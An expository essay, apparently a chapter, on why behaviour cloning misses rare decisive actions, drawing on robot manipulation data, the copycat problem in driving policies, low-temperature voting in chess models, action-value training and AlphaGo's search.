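In another robot simulator, LIBERO, repetition did little. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ten tasks, with camera images and written instructions as input. The full dataset had 38 to 47 demonstrations per task. The long-tailed version had 46 for the most common task and 5 for the rarest. Cutting the demonstrations of putting a bowl on top of a cabinet from 47 to 8 reduced success on that task from 52.2% to zero. Cutting those of putting a tin of soup in a basket from 47 to 11 reduced success from 68.9% to 14.4%.

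Zhu and colleagues then sampled the rare tasks more often during training. Their strongest setting raised the rarest task's share from about 3% to 8%, but average success across the ten tasks rose only from 26.5% to 27.1%. Two weaker settings both lowered it to 25.1%. The long-tailed data had mainly hurt performance on the first part of each rare task, when the arm approaches the object. Repeating the same five demonstrations adds no examples of reaching for a bottle in a new position.

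The sizes of these drops may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues followed the same protocol with the same type of model, and success on the bowl task fell only from 54.6% to 36.7%. The teams' results also differ on the most common task, which had 46 demonstrations in both datasets. When the other tasks lost data, success on it fell from 78.9% to 56.7% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but rose from 56.6% to 68.4% in Chen and colleagues'. Demonstrations of other tasks can help by teaching shared skills or hurt by competing for the same parameters, and these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

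### The copycat problem

Drivers and robot operators rarely change what they are doing from one instant to the next. A policy that makes ten decisions a second can therefore predict the expert's actions very well by repeating the previous one, and it will be wrong only when the expert switches to a different action.

Suppose a car waits for 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away. The recording contains 300 decisions, and the expert changes action in only one of them. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is therefore right 99.7% of the time. But when the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action. It starts with the brake on, so the car never moves.

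Drivers often brake or wait at lights, but the moments when they change what they are doing, by starting to brake or releasing the brake, take up a tiny share of the recording. These moments are often decisive, since a driver who starts braking a second late may hit the car ahead.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the "copycat problem" and proposed two conditions for it. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the policy must be able to recover the previous action from its inputs. The second condition is easy to meet even when the previous action isn't itself an input. Two successive camera images show how fast the car is moving and whether it is speeding up, which roughly reveals how the driver was using the pedals.

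*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) described a version of the fault as the "inertia problem". In the recordings, cars at low speed were often waiting, so they did not accelerate. The cloned policy learned to associate low speed with staying put, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

Removing the past images would prevent some of this copying, but a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A driving policy may need past images to brake in time, but they also make it easy for the policy to score well without responding to the road.

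Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gave a rough condition for when training will favour copying. If the copycat has a squared error of 1 at each change and 0 everywhere else, its average squared error equals the share of frames with changes. Training will then favour copying over good driving if a good driver's average squared error is larger than that share. For example, if changes make up 0.5% of the frames, the copycat's average squared error is 0.005. A policy that reacts to every light and hazard but differs from the expert by 0.1 throughout has an average squared error of 0.01, twice the copycat's.

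Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument isn't rigorous. Another setting of the network's weights might drive well and have a lower error than the copycat. But training would still have to find it, and copying is much easier to learn than recognising a brake light.

### Weighting the moments of change

Wen and colleagues' remedy relies on finding the moments when copying past actions fails. They train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, without images, then run it over the demonstrations and record its squared error on each frame. The error is low while the car waits at the light and jumps when the expert pulls away.

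Training the real policy, which does use the images, gives more weight to frames with large errors. In the driving experiments, the top 10% of frames counted five times as much as the rest. This raises their combined share of the loss from 10% to about 36%, so a policy that just repeats itself no longer scores well. Finding the frames took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset, and the method doesn't change how the finished policy runs.

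*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) tested policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a public dataset of 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert. Each policy attempted 100 test drives through dense traffic. The paper's appendix also breaks down each policy's errors on recorded drives that were not in its training data. The errors below are in hundredths.

| Policy | Error on the 10% of frames with most change | Error on other frames | Average error | Drives completed |
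|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 4.22 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 42.7% |
| Image history | 4.81 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 33.0% |
| Image history, changes weighted | 3.73 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 43.4% |

The ordinary history policy had the lowest average error and completed the fewest drives. Weighting the changes increased the policy's error on 90% of the frames and on average, but the policy completed about ten more drives in every hundred.

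The weighted policy was no better than the one-image policy at completing drives, but it had fewer collisions (about 43 versus 48). Wen and colleagues suggest that history helped little here because the simulator supplied the car's speed as a separate input. When they withheld the speed, the one-image policy completed 9.2% of drives, the ordinary history policy 25.7% and the weighted policy 36.8%. The weighted policy also had a lower error than the ordinary history policy on every kind of frame.

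It even had a lower unweighted error on the training data, at 1.67 hundredths compared with 2.17, although ordinary training is meant to minimise exactly that error. The same network could therefore fit the average better, but ordinary training had produced something close to copying. In this case, the neglect of rare moments came partly from limited training, and not from the average alone.

In three simulated robots that learned to hop, run and walk from images, the best version of the method raised reward by 25% to 33% over ordinary cloning with history.

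Performance depended heavily on which frames received more weight. When Wen and colleagues instead grouped the expert's actions into six types and gave more weight to the rarer types, the policy completed only 20.3% of drives with the speed input, fewer than with no weighting. Weighting braking by how common it is gives the first moment of braking the same weight as the twentieth second of sitting still with the brake on.

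Too much weight on the changes caused a different failure, in which the car sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that errors in the recordings could receive high weights, since a slip of the expert's hand is as hard to predict from past actions as an emergency stop. The method measures how unexpected an action is rather than its action-value, so it gives extra weight to a pointless lane change but not to a driver's decision to keep braking for an obstacle that is still there.

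### Copying in newer policies

Several later methods try to stop a policy from using its previous action at all. The 2020 paper that named the problem trained a network to discard that information, and *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposed a network design that prevents the policy from learning to act on it. But past actions are sometimes useful, for instance when a robot has to finish a movement the way it began.

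Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether more recent robot policies still copy their previous actions. They measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous one, and did the same for the experts. Policies that output a single best-fitting action were more predictable than the experts, as the copycat problem would suggest. Diffusion policies erred in the other direction, with actions that depended on the previous ones roughly 10 to 100 times less than the experts' did.

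For diffusion policies, Torne and colleagues therefore recommend the opposite of the earlier remedies. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it retains more information about what it has done. They report that this tripled the performance of policies with long histories.

Some of the trouble with long histories may come from a shortage of data. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies on tasks such as pushing a block and lifting an object. With little data, a longer history reduced success on some tasks, but adding demonstrations and improving the network design both narrowed the gap. They note that nobody has yet rigorously tested the extent to which diffusion policies mistake a correlate of the expert's action for its cause, which is the broader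 error behind copying.

Driving planners can still use the car's own motion as a shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner with no view of the road that scored competitively on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, by using the car's status and past path. Many of the scenes were simple, and a similar planner failed on a newer benchmark with less straight driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites tests in which planners barely changed their output when the camera images were severely corrupted, but reacted strongly to changes in the car's reported speed. Those tests don't show whether the planners failed to detect what was on the road or detected it but didn't act on it.

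A robot policy can neglect its instructions for the same reason. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) proves that if the image almost always reveals which instruction the robot has received, ignoring the instruction raises a policy's log loss only slightly. Suppose 99% of the demonstrations in one kitchen scene show a bowl being put on a plate, and 1% show it being put in the sink. Ignoring the instruction raises the average log loss by at most 0.056, but the robot will usually put the bowl on the plate when someone asks it to put the bowl in the sink.

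## When the right move is one that most experts would not play

Even with plenty of data, a large network and long training, a policy can miss a decisive action because most of the experts it copies would have done something else. For example, only one expert in a hundred plays the quiet chess move in the invented archive.

### The average of many experts

Suppose k experts contribute equally to the records, and expert i takes action u in situation x with probability πᵢ(u | x). The policy with the lowest log loss is then the average of the experts:

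π(u | x) = [π₁(u | x) + … + πₖ(u | x)]/k.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves that a policy that averages its experts' action probabilities can't earn more reward than the best of those experts. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so the policy's reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. More data or a bigger network doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function.

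If one expert in twenty always finds a winning move and the other nineteen never do, the imitation policy plays it 5% of the time. In that position, it does as well as an expert picked at random.

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have produced any given record. In practice a record may contain clues about who is playing, such as the quality of the earlier moves, and a model that uses them could give more weight to the stronger players' moves. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

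### Temperature as a vote

A policy doesn't have to choose actions in proportion to their learned probabilities. Engineers often set a sampling temperature, τ. The standard rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_τ(u | x) = π(u | x)^(1/τ) / Σᵥ π(v | x)^(1/τ).

A temperature τ of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more probable actions, and as τ approaches 0 the policy always takes the most probable one. If each expert has one preferred move, the most probable move is the one with the most votes. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the winning move may have less than half the votes.

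The table applies the rule to two invented positions. In the first, 5% of experts play the correct move and the other 95% all play the same alternative. In the second, 30% play the correct move and the rest split evenly among ten alternatives.

| Temperature | Correct move starts at 5%, one rival at 95% | Correct move starts at 30%, ten rivals at 7% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 65% |
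| 0.25 | 0.0008% | 97% |

Most experts miss the correct move in both positions, but at a lower temperature the model almost never plays it in one and almost always plays it in the other.

Zhang and colleagues' temperature rule takes the exponential of π(u | x)/τ, whereas the standard rule in effect uses the logarithm of the probability. For the 5% move, their formula gives 29% at τ = 1 and 2.7% at τ = 0.25. The two rules agree as τ approaches 0, which is the only case that matters for the proofs. But in their experiments, a temperature of 1 gives the model's original distribution, as it does under the standard rule.

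There is a proof that a policy can beat its best expert at low temperatures if and only if always taking the most probable action beats that expert. This can happen even when every expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each play the right move 40% of the time, but one plays mistake A the other 60% of the time and the other plays mistake B. Averaged over the two experts, the right move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 30%, so always taking the most probable action picks the right move every time.

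The vote can even preserve the knowledge of a single specialist, if the other experts' errors are scattered. Zhang and colleagues consider experts who each play perfectly in their own type of position and at random everywhere else. With 20 experts and 30 legal moves, the specialist's move gets an average probability of 8.2% and every other move gets 3.2%, so the specialist wins the vote. The quiet chess move loses because the 99 experts who miss it all make the same mistake of recapturing.

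### Chess models that outplay their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human games from Lichess, a free chess website. They made three training sets from about a billion games played between January and October 2023, limiting the sets to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on each set. The models learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

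Each model played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strength settings, which the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale. A model forfeited the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated this at temperatures from 0.001, where the model almost always takes its most probable continuation, to 1.5, where its choices are more random than those of the players it was trained to imitate.

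At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, surpassing every player they learned from, the first by roughly 500 points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from at any temperature.

Lowering the temperature improved the model's legal moves, though some of the benefit might also come from making fewer illegal ones. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 and sampled 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1 for each of the model's turns. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the model's average chance of winning per position from 37.8% to 39.95%. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

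The improvement was uneven, with gains of more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from a small share of positions, probably the ones that decide games. In one of their examples, Black's rook is pinned to the queen and only one rook move avoids losing a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model chooses that move more consistently. Voting makes this decisive move more likely because it was already the model's most probable choice.

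They suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, so averaging over many such players removes the errors. But players rated 1500 may share weaknesses, which averaging can't remove. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the players' choices did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, most middle-game positions occur only once, so this measure mainly covers openings and endgames.

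Three models are weak evidence for this explanation. The two successful models also reached about the same rating despite training on different players, so 1500 may be close to the limit for a network of this size that has to follow the game from text.

Exact positions seldom repeat in the middle game, so the vote there is also less literal than the theory suggests. The model combines the moves experts chose in positions it represents as similar, so the outcome depends on how it groups them. If it groups a position where a sacrifice wins with a hundred where the same sacrifice fails, it favors another move, even if every expert would have played the sacrifice in that position.

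Lower temperatures also helped language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In a simulation with five experts who made different errors when labelling data, a model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the experts were varied enough and the temperature was low.

### Voting removes blunders and insights

A weak chess player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then leave the queen where the opponent can take it. Other players blunder at different moments, so a model trained to imitate them all gives the blunder a low probability in any one position, and sampling at a low temperature removes it. Low-temperature sampling also removes a winning move that only a few players find. It would almost never choose Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo, which had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

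Voting can still improve play if blunders are more common than insights. Suppose that in one position 10% of players make a blunder that lowers their winning chance by 40 percentage points, while in another 1% find a brilliant move that raises it by 40 points. Voting gains 4 points on average in the first position and loses 0.4 in the second. If the two kinds of position are equally common, the policy becomes much stronger but never plays the brilliant move.

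Raising the temperature back to 1 wouldn't solve this, because the policy would play the brilliant move only once in a hundred attempts and would bring back all the blunders. Averaging the experts' moves loses most of the value of the insight before anyone lowers the temperature.

*Transcendence* measures the net effect of voting on playing strength, but doesn't count how many good minority moves voting discards. Zhang and colleagues show that voting removes errors, but they write that the effect "does not offer any evidence for a model being able to produce novel solutions" beyond the capability of human experts.

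### How well models predict human moves

Some chess models are built only to predict what a person will play, so their accuracy shows more directly what cloning captures. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia predicts the move to which its network gives the highest probability, without searching ahead. In those rating bands it matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, while engines built to win matched at most 46%. Adding a small amount of search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

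Maia predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. It was also more accurate when the best move was decisive, meaning far better than the second best. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out that the only good move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. Most decisive chess moves are obvious in this way, so Maia could predict them more accurately on average and still fail to predict the few that most players miss.

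Maia's accuracy fell for players rated above 1900, who were outside the range of its training data. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. It predicted 51.7% of moves by players rated up to 1600, 54.2% by those between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9% by those above 2000. Like Maia, it was less accurate on worse moves. Tang and colleagues say the very best players remain difficult to model because their moves are complex and deep.

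More recent models do better at high ratings. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) went back to separate networks for 14 rating bands, with about 9 million parameters per network. He tested these networks, Maia-2 and the newer Maia-3 on the same 4.8 million positions, each from a different fast game played in April 2026.

| Rating of the player | Maia-2 | ChessMimic | Largest Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
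| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| 1900–2000 | 54.4% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

For both newer models, the strongest players are now the easiest to predict. Strong players make fewer random errors and probably agree more often on the best move. But a match rate of 60% doesn't show which moves the model got wrong. As with the two policies compared at the start, a model could gain accuracy on routine moves while missing the ones that win games.

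Johnson also tested ChessMimic on 74,424 Lichess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Taking the model's most probable move is the same as voting at a temperature of zero. The columns below show three of the 14 networks, identified by the ratings of the players they imitate.

| Type of puzzle | 1000–1100 | 1500–1600 | 2200 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 65.3% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
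| Checkmate in one move | 84.5% | 88.7% | 95.1% |
| Undefended piece to capture | 85.1% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Quiet move | 51.4% | 56.0% | 65.2% |
| Sacrifice | 28.3% | 31.9% | 43.2% |

The network for the strongest players almost always finds an immediate checkmate but misses more than half of the sacrifice puzzles. On 8,540 of the harder puzzles, it gave more than half of its probability to a single wrong move, so a lower temperature would only make it play that move more often.

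The results don't show how many strong players would have found each sacrifice during a game. If most would have missed it, the network is imitating them correctly. Otherwise, it has failed to learn something those players know, perhaps because it had too few similar examples or because choosing the move requires calculation. The labels also apply to whole puzzles, so in some puzzles the sacrifice comes after the first move. The benchmark still shows that a model can predict strong players well overall and do poorly on a recognisable class of winning moves.

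### Rare brilliant moves and rare mistakes

Models of human play tend to give low probabilities to mistakes, and often to winning sacrifices too. Frequency alone can't distinguish the two. If 1% of experts play a move, behaviour cloning gives it a probability of 1%, whether it wins by force or loses a piece.

Rarity is weak evidence of brilliance because mistakes are so much more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 recorded moves include 10 brilliant ones, 500 mistakes and 9,490 ordinary moves. A model of human play gives a probability below 2% to 80% of the brilliant moves, 40% of the mistakes and 1% of the ordinary moves. That makes 8 brilliant moves, 200 mistakes and about 95 ordinary moves with low probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a low-probability move is brilliant is

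8/(8 + 200 + 95) ≈ 2.6%.

A low-probability move has about a 2.6% chance of being brilliant. This is 26 times the base rate of 0.1%, but a policy that copied every such move would still copy 25 mistakes for each brilliant one. If stronger players made a tenth as many mistakes and the other rates stayed the same, the chance would rise only to about 6%. To tell brilliant moves from mistakes, the learner needs other information, such as a label for the value of each move.

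Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, used chess engines to supply such information. They collected 8,574 games from popular Lichess study pages, where users annotate moves, and found 820 moves marked as brilliant with two exclamation marks. For each move, they ran searches of between 10 and 100,000 positions with both Leela Chess Zero, a very strong program that learned by playing against itself, and an engine that used a Maia network rated about 1900. They then trained a small neural network to tell brilliant moves from others using the engines' evaluations and the shape of their searches.

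The classifier was correct about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model that used only the engines' final estimates of the winning chances reached 61%, and adding the estimates from shorter searches raised that to 68%. Brilliant moves tended to get poor ratings after a search of 10 positions and better ones as the search grew, but the Maia engine continued to underrate them.

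To test how much the weaker engine's evaluation mattered, Zaidi and Guerzhoy replaced its estimate of the winning chances after each move with the lowest possible value. The classifier's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.026, a small but statistically clear effect. With the strong engine's evaluation held fixed, the classifier scores a move as more brilliant when the weaker engine underrates it. Comparing the two evaluations could separate insights from mistakes, because a mistake should get a low rating from both engines and a brilliant move only from the weaker one.

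The study didn't test that separation directly. Its comparison moves were those users had marked as good or annotated in some other way, apparently excluding moves marked as bad. The labels also record what anonymous users admired, which may differ from how much a move improved the chance of winning.

The classifier's flags would also be much less reliable in ordinary games, where brilliant moves are rarer. It caught 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. When half the moves are brilliant, about 83% of the moves it flags are brilliant. If only 1 in 1,000 is brilliant, as in the invented example, and the error rates stay the same, that figure falls to about 0.5%. A classifier like this could produce a shortlist for a stronger check, but a policy trained on everything it flagged would learn mostly from moves that weren't brilliant.

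### Modelling experts separately

If good minority moves come mainly from the strongest players, another remedy is to give the model each player's rating as an input during training and set that rating high when the model plays. Suppose top players contribute 2% of the records, half of them find the quiet move, and nobody else does. A policy that averages over all players gives the move a probability of 1%, but a policy conditioned on a top rating gives it 50%.

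ChessMimic's puzzle results partly fit this pattern. Its network for players rated above 2200 reached 43.2% accuracy on sacrifice puzzles, compared with 28.3% for the 1000–1100 network. But a model conditioned on skill still averages over everyone at that skill level. If one in a hundred players at every rating finds a move, the model gives that move a 1% probability at every rating.

Splitting the data also has a drawback, because models trained separately can't learn from each other's players. Tang and colleagues checked how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily as they increased the player's rating. This happened in about 27% of positions for Maia-2, which shares one network across all ratings, but in only about 1% for the separate Maia networks. Real players presumably improve more smoothly, so much of the variation between the separate networks is probably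 noise.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that chess models trained on thousands of players drift towards average behaviour, in which "rare but effective strategies are suppressed". To separate individual players, they made ten copies of a model trained on millions of Lichess games and trained each copy on the games of one grandmaster. The grandmasters included Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Viswanathan Anand. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for well-formed, legal moves.

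The final system combines the five best copies. Some layers are a simple average of the five. In the others, a small network called a router selects two of the grandmaster models based on the game so far and blends their outputs. In principle, this could let the system play a move that only a minority of grandmasters would choose. If one grandmaster in ten always plays it, a pooled model gives it 10% and it loses the vote, but that grandmaster's own model gives it close to 100%. The system can then play the move if the router picks that grandmaster's model.

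The experiments show that the combined system is a stronger player than the original model, the individual grandmaster models and a plain average of their weights. It outscored them all at each of the six Stockfish levels tested, from 0 to 5, though its lead over the plain average was at most about 3 points out of 100. These are weak settings of Stockfish. Frisoni and colleagues put the grandmaster models well below a rating of 2600, while the players in the grandmaster games they collected had an average rating of 2816.

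The models also picked up something of each player's style. After training on each grandmaster's games, they predicted an average of 48.3% of the grandmasters' moves in unseen games, excluding openings, up from 46.3% for the original model. The gain ranged from almost nothing for Alireza Firouzja to 4.7 percentage points for Anish Giri. Given a model's games, a separate network that compares playing styles usually ranked the right grandmaster among the three to five closest matches out of ten.

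None of these measurements isolates rare, effective moves. A higher score could come from fewer blunders, and a 2-point gain in prediction could come from ordinary preferences, such as which bishop a player tends to keep. Frisoni and colleagues describe a game in which the system sacrificed a rook for an attack, which reminded them of Nakamura. But one game doesn't show that the system finds sound sacrifices more often than a pooled model does.

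Rewarding legal moves during training may even have discouraged unusual play. It increased the share of draws for all ten grandmaster models and reduced the share of wins for eight of them. Frisoni and colleagues describe the resulting style as more cautious and note that the models often failed to deliver checkmate in winning positions.

Separate models also do not solve two of the original difficulties. The router learns from game records, so it has no independent signal of which grandmaster's unusual choice is correct. Each grandmaster model still averages over that player's games, and in matches against Stockfish it always played its most probable move. If Nakamura sacrifices a rook in one of every twenty positions that the model can't distinguish, and plays the same safe move in the other nineteen, his model will choose the safe move every time.

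## Copying the choice without the calculation behind it

When Nakamura sacrifices a rook, the game record shows the move but not the alternatives he considered, how bad they were, or the lines he calculated to check that the attack worked. He uses that calculation to tell a position where the sacrifice wins from nineteen similar ones where it fails. A policy trained only on his choices has to learn the difference some other way.

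### What a best-move label leaves out

A recorded move looks the same in the training data whether it was the only good move or one of five, and log loss penalises the learner equally for missing it in either case. Action-values for these two positions might show a gap of 60 percentage points between the best and second-best moves in the first and no gap in the second, so training on them would give the learner information about where a mistake does the most harm.

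Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this missing information matters in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They built a dataset called ChessBench by having Stockfish 16 label the positions from 10 million Lichess games in three ways. An action-value is Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance after a particular legal move, a state-value is its estimate for the position as a whole, and the third label is the move Stockfish rates best.

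Training a network on the third label is behaviour cloning with the engine as the expert. There is only one expert, so disagreement between players can't explain a poor result. The cloned network plays its most probable legal move. The action-value network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. The state-value network scores the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

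The table compares networks with 9 million parameters, trained on labels from 1 million of the games. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution.

| What the network learned to predict | Matches Stockfish's best move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| State-values | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Action-values | 63.0% | 83.3% |

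The cloned network matches Stockfish's choice nearly as often as the state-value network does, but it solves far fewer puzzles. Its mistakes therefore seem to occur more often in positions where the choice of move matters. Part of the difference arises because errors compound in puzzles that need several correct moves. When several moves tie for best, the Stockfish label is an arbitrary one of them, so some mismatches in ordinary positions don't weaken play.

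### The same test with equal data

The action-value network had much more training data than the cloned network. It had a label for each legal move, and a position has about 29 on average, so the same million games gave it 1.6 billion labels instead of 55 million. Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three networks on 40 million labels each and had them play one another. The ratings below are relative to the cloned network.

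| What the network learned to predict | Same number of games | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (behaviour cloning) | 0 | 0 |
| State-values | +257 | +264 |
| Action-values | +492 | +252 |

On the Elo scale, a player with a 492-point lead is expected to score about 94% against the weaker player, and one with a 252-point lead about 81%. When the networks were trained on equal numbers of labels, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network and was slightly worse on most measures. Its lead over the cloned network shrank by about half but remained large, so more data explains much, but not all, of the original gap.

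The researchers' main explanation for the rest of the gap is that a best-move label keeps only the top-ranked move from the engine's evaluations. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

A cloned policy runs its network once per turn, while the other two policies run theirs once for every legal move. The state-value policy also uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead. This extra computation may account for some of the advantage, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of better labels.

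How often each position appeared in training mattered even more than the type of label. The researchers normally kept one copy of each position. When they instead sampled positions at their frequency in real games, which gives common openings much more weight, the action-value network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

Action-values require something that can evaluate moves nobody played. Labelling ChessBench took Stockfish the equivalent of about 8,900 days on a single processor thread. No comparable engine exists for driving, and a driver can't report what would have happened at every steering angle she didn't choose.

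### How strong a network can be without search

A network trained on good enough labels can play chess very well without calculating ahead. Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 270 million parameters, on 15.3 billion action-values. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. It had learned to approximate the results of Stockfish's search in positions it had never seen.

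The network had a little help finishing games, because it sometimes switched between different ways of winning instead of completing one. When its top five moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.

Against other programs, the same network had a rating of only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign when they are losing, even if the network might fail to finish the win, while programs play on. Human and computer players on Lichess also seldom meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs are also better at punishing tactical mistakes. Strong chess players who reviewed the network's games found that when it lost to a program, the cause was usually a single blunder. In one game, it took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move.

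The reviewers also noticed that the network often sacrificed material. Some sacrifices were correct, but at least one was unsound according to Stockfish and succeeded only because the human opponent blundered six moves later. The network can therefore produce the kind of move that a policy cloned from ordinary players tends to miss, but it can't check that the move works.

### Searching before choosing

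AlphaGo combined imitation with calculation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, five months before the match with Lee Sedol.

The first stage was behaviour cloning. A policy network trained on positions from 160,000 human games learned to predict 57% of the players' moves in positions held back for testing. Small gains in accuracy went with large gains in strength. Among three sizes of network playing without search, the largest predicted 55.9% of moves and won 67% of its games against the middle one. The smallest predicted 54.6% and won 36% against the same opponent. This supports using match rates, at least to compare networks of the same design trained on the same data.

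In the second stage, a copy of the cloned policy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training raised the probability of the moves the copy made in games it won and lowered the probability of those it made in games it lost. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original cloned policy.

The researchers then trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on the human games, but the network memorised the results, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share the same outcome. They solved this by training on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

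During a game, AlphaGo used these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. At each position x in the tree, a simulation follows the move u with the highest value of

Q(x, u) + cP(u | x)√N/(1 + n).

Q(x, u) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P(u | x) is the probability the cloned policy gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that chose this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and uses the average to update Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it simulated most often.

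The cloned policy suggests moves and the search tests them. A move the policy gives only a 1% probability will get more simulations if the first few go well, and AlphaGo may end up playing it. But the search can take a long time to reach a very improbable move. If all the moves look equally good, the search tries them roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, so a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets its first simulation after about 10,000 others.

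The same formula selects the opponent's moves in the search tree. AlphaGo may have been unprepared for Lee's move 78 partly because its search had spent little time on such an unlikely move, although the version that played Lee was newer than the one in the paper.

Silver and colleagues found that the cloned policy guided the search better than the stronger self-play policy. They suggest that human players choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The cloned policy alone was rated 1517, compared with 2890 for the complete program on one machine. Imitation was therefore useful for proposing moves but much weaker than the complete program at choosing between them.

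AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess without human games. Its policy network learned to predict the moves its search preferred, so it was copying an expert that calculates. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero on their 10,000 puzzles, with and without search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
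| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

AlphaZero's policy network was trained on the results of millions of searches, but it solved little more than half the puzzles by itself. The same program with search solved nearly all of them. The value network, used to compare the positions after each legal move, scored in between. Leela's policy network did much better alone, so a stronger network can learn more of the calculation. But it still failed on 11.4% of the puzzles, compared with 0.4% when search was added.

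### Reinforcement learning has to find the action first

AlphaGo's second stage was an early case of a sequence that is now common for language models and robots, in which engineers first clone a policy and then improve it by reinforcement learning. The policy makes many attempts, a scoring rule marks them, and training makes the successful choices more probable. The learner can discover that an action is good only if it tries it. Suppose the cloned policy takes the winning action with probability q. The chance that it does so at least once in k independent tries is

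1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is 1 in 10,000, as estimated for moves 37 and 78, it takes about 6,900 tries to have an even chance of at least one success. A chess program can replay a position that many times quickly, but a robot that needs one minute per attempt would have to work for almost five days.

A solution can be this rare even if none of its steps is unusual. If it needs ten steps and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time, it will produce the whole sequence about once in 10,000 attempts.

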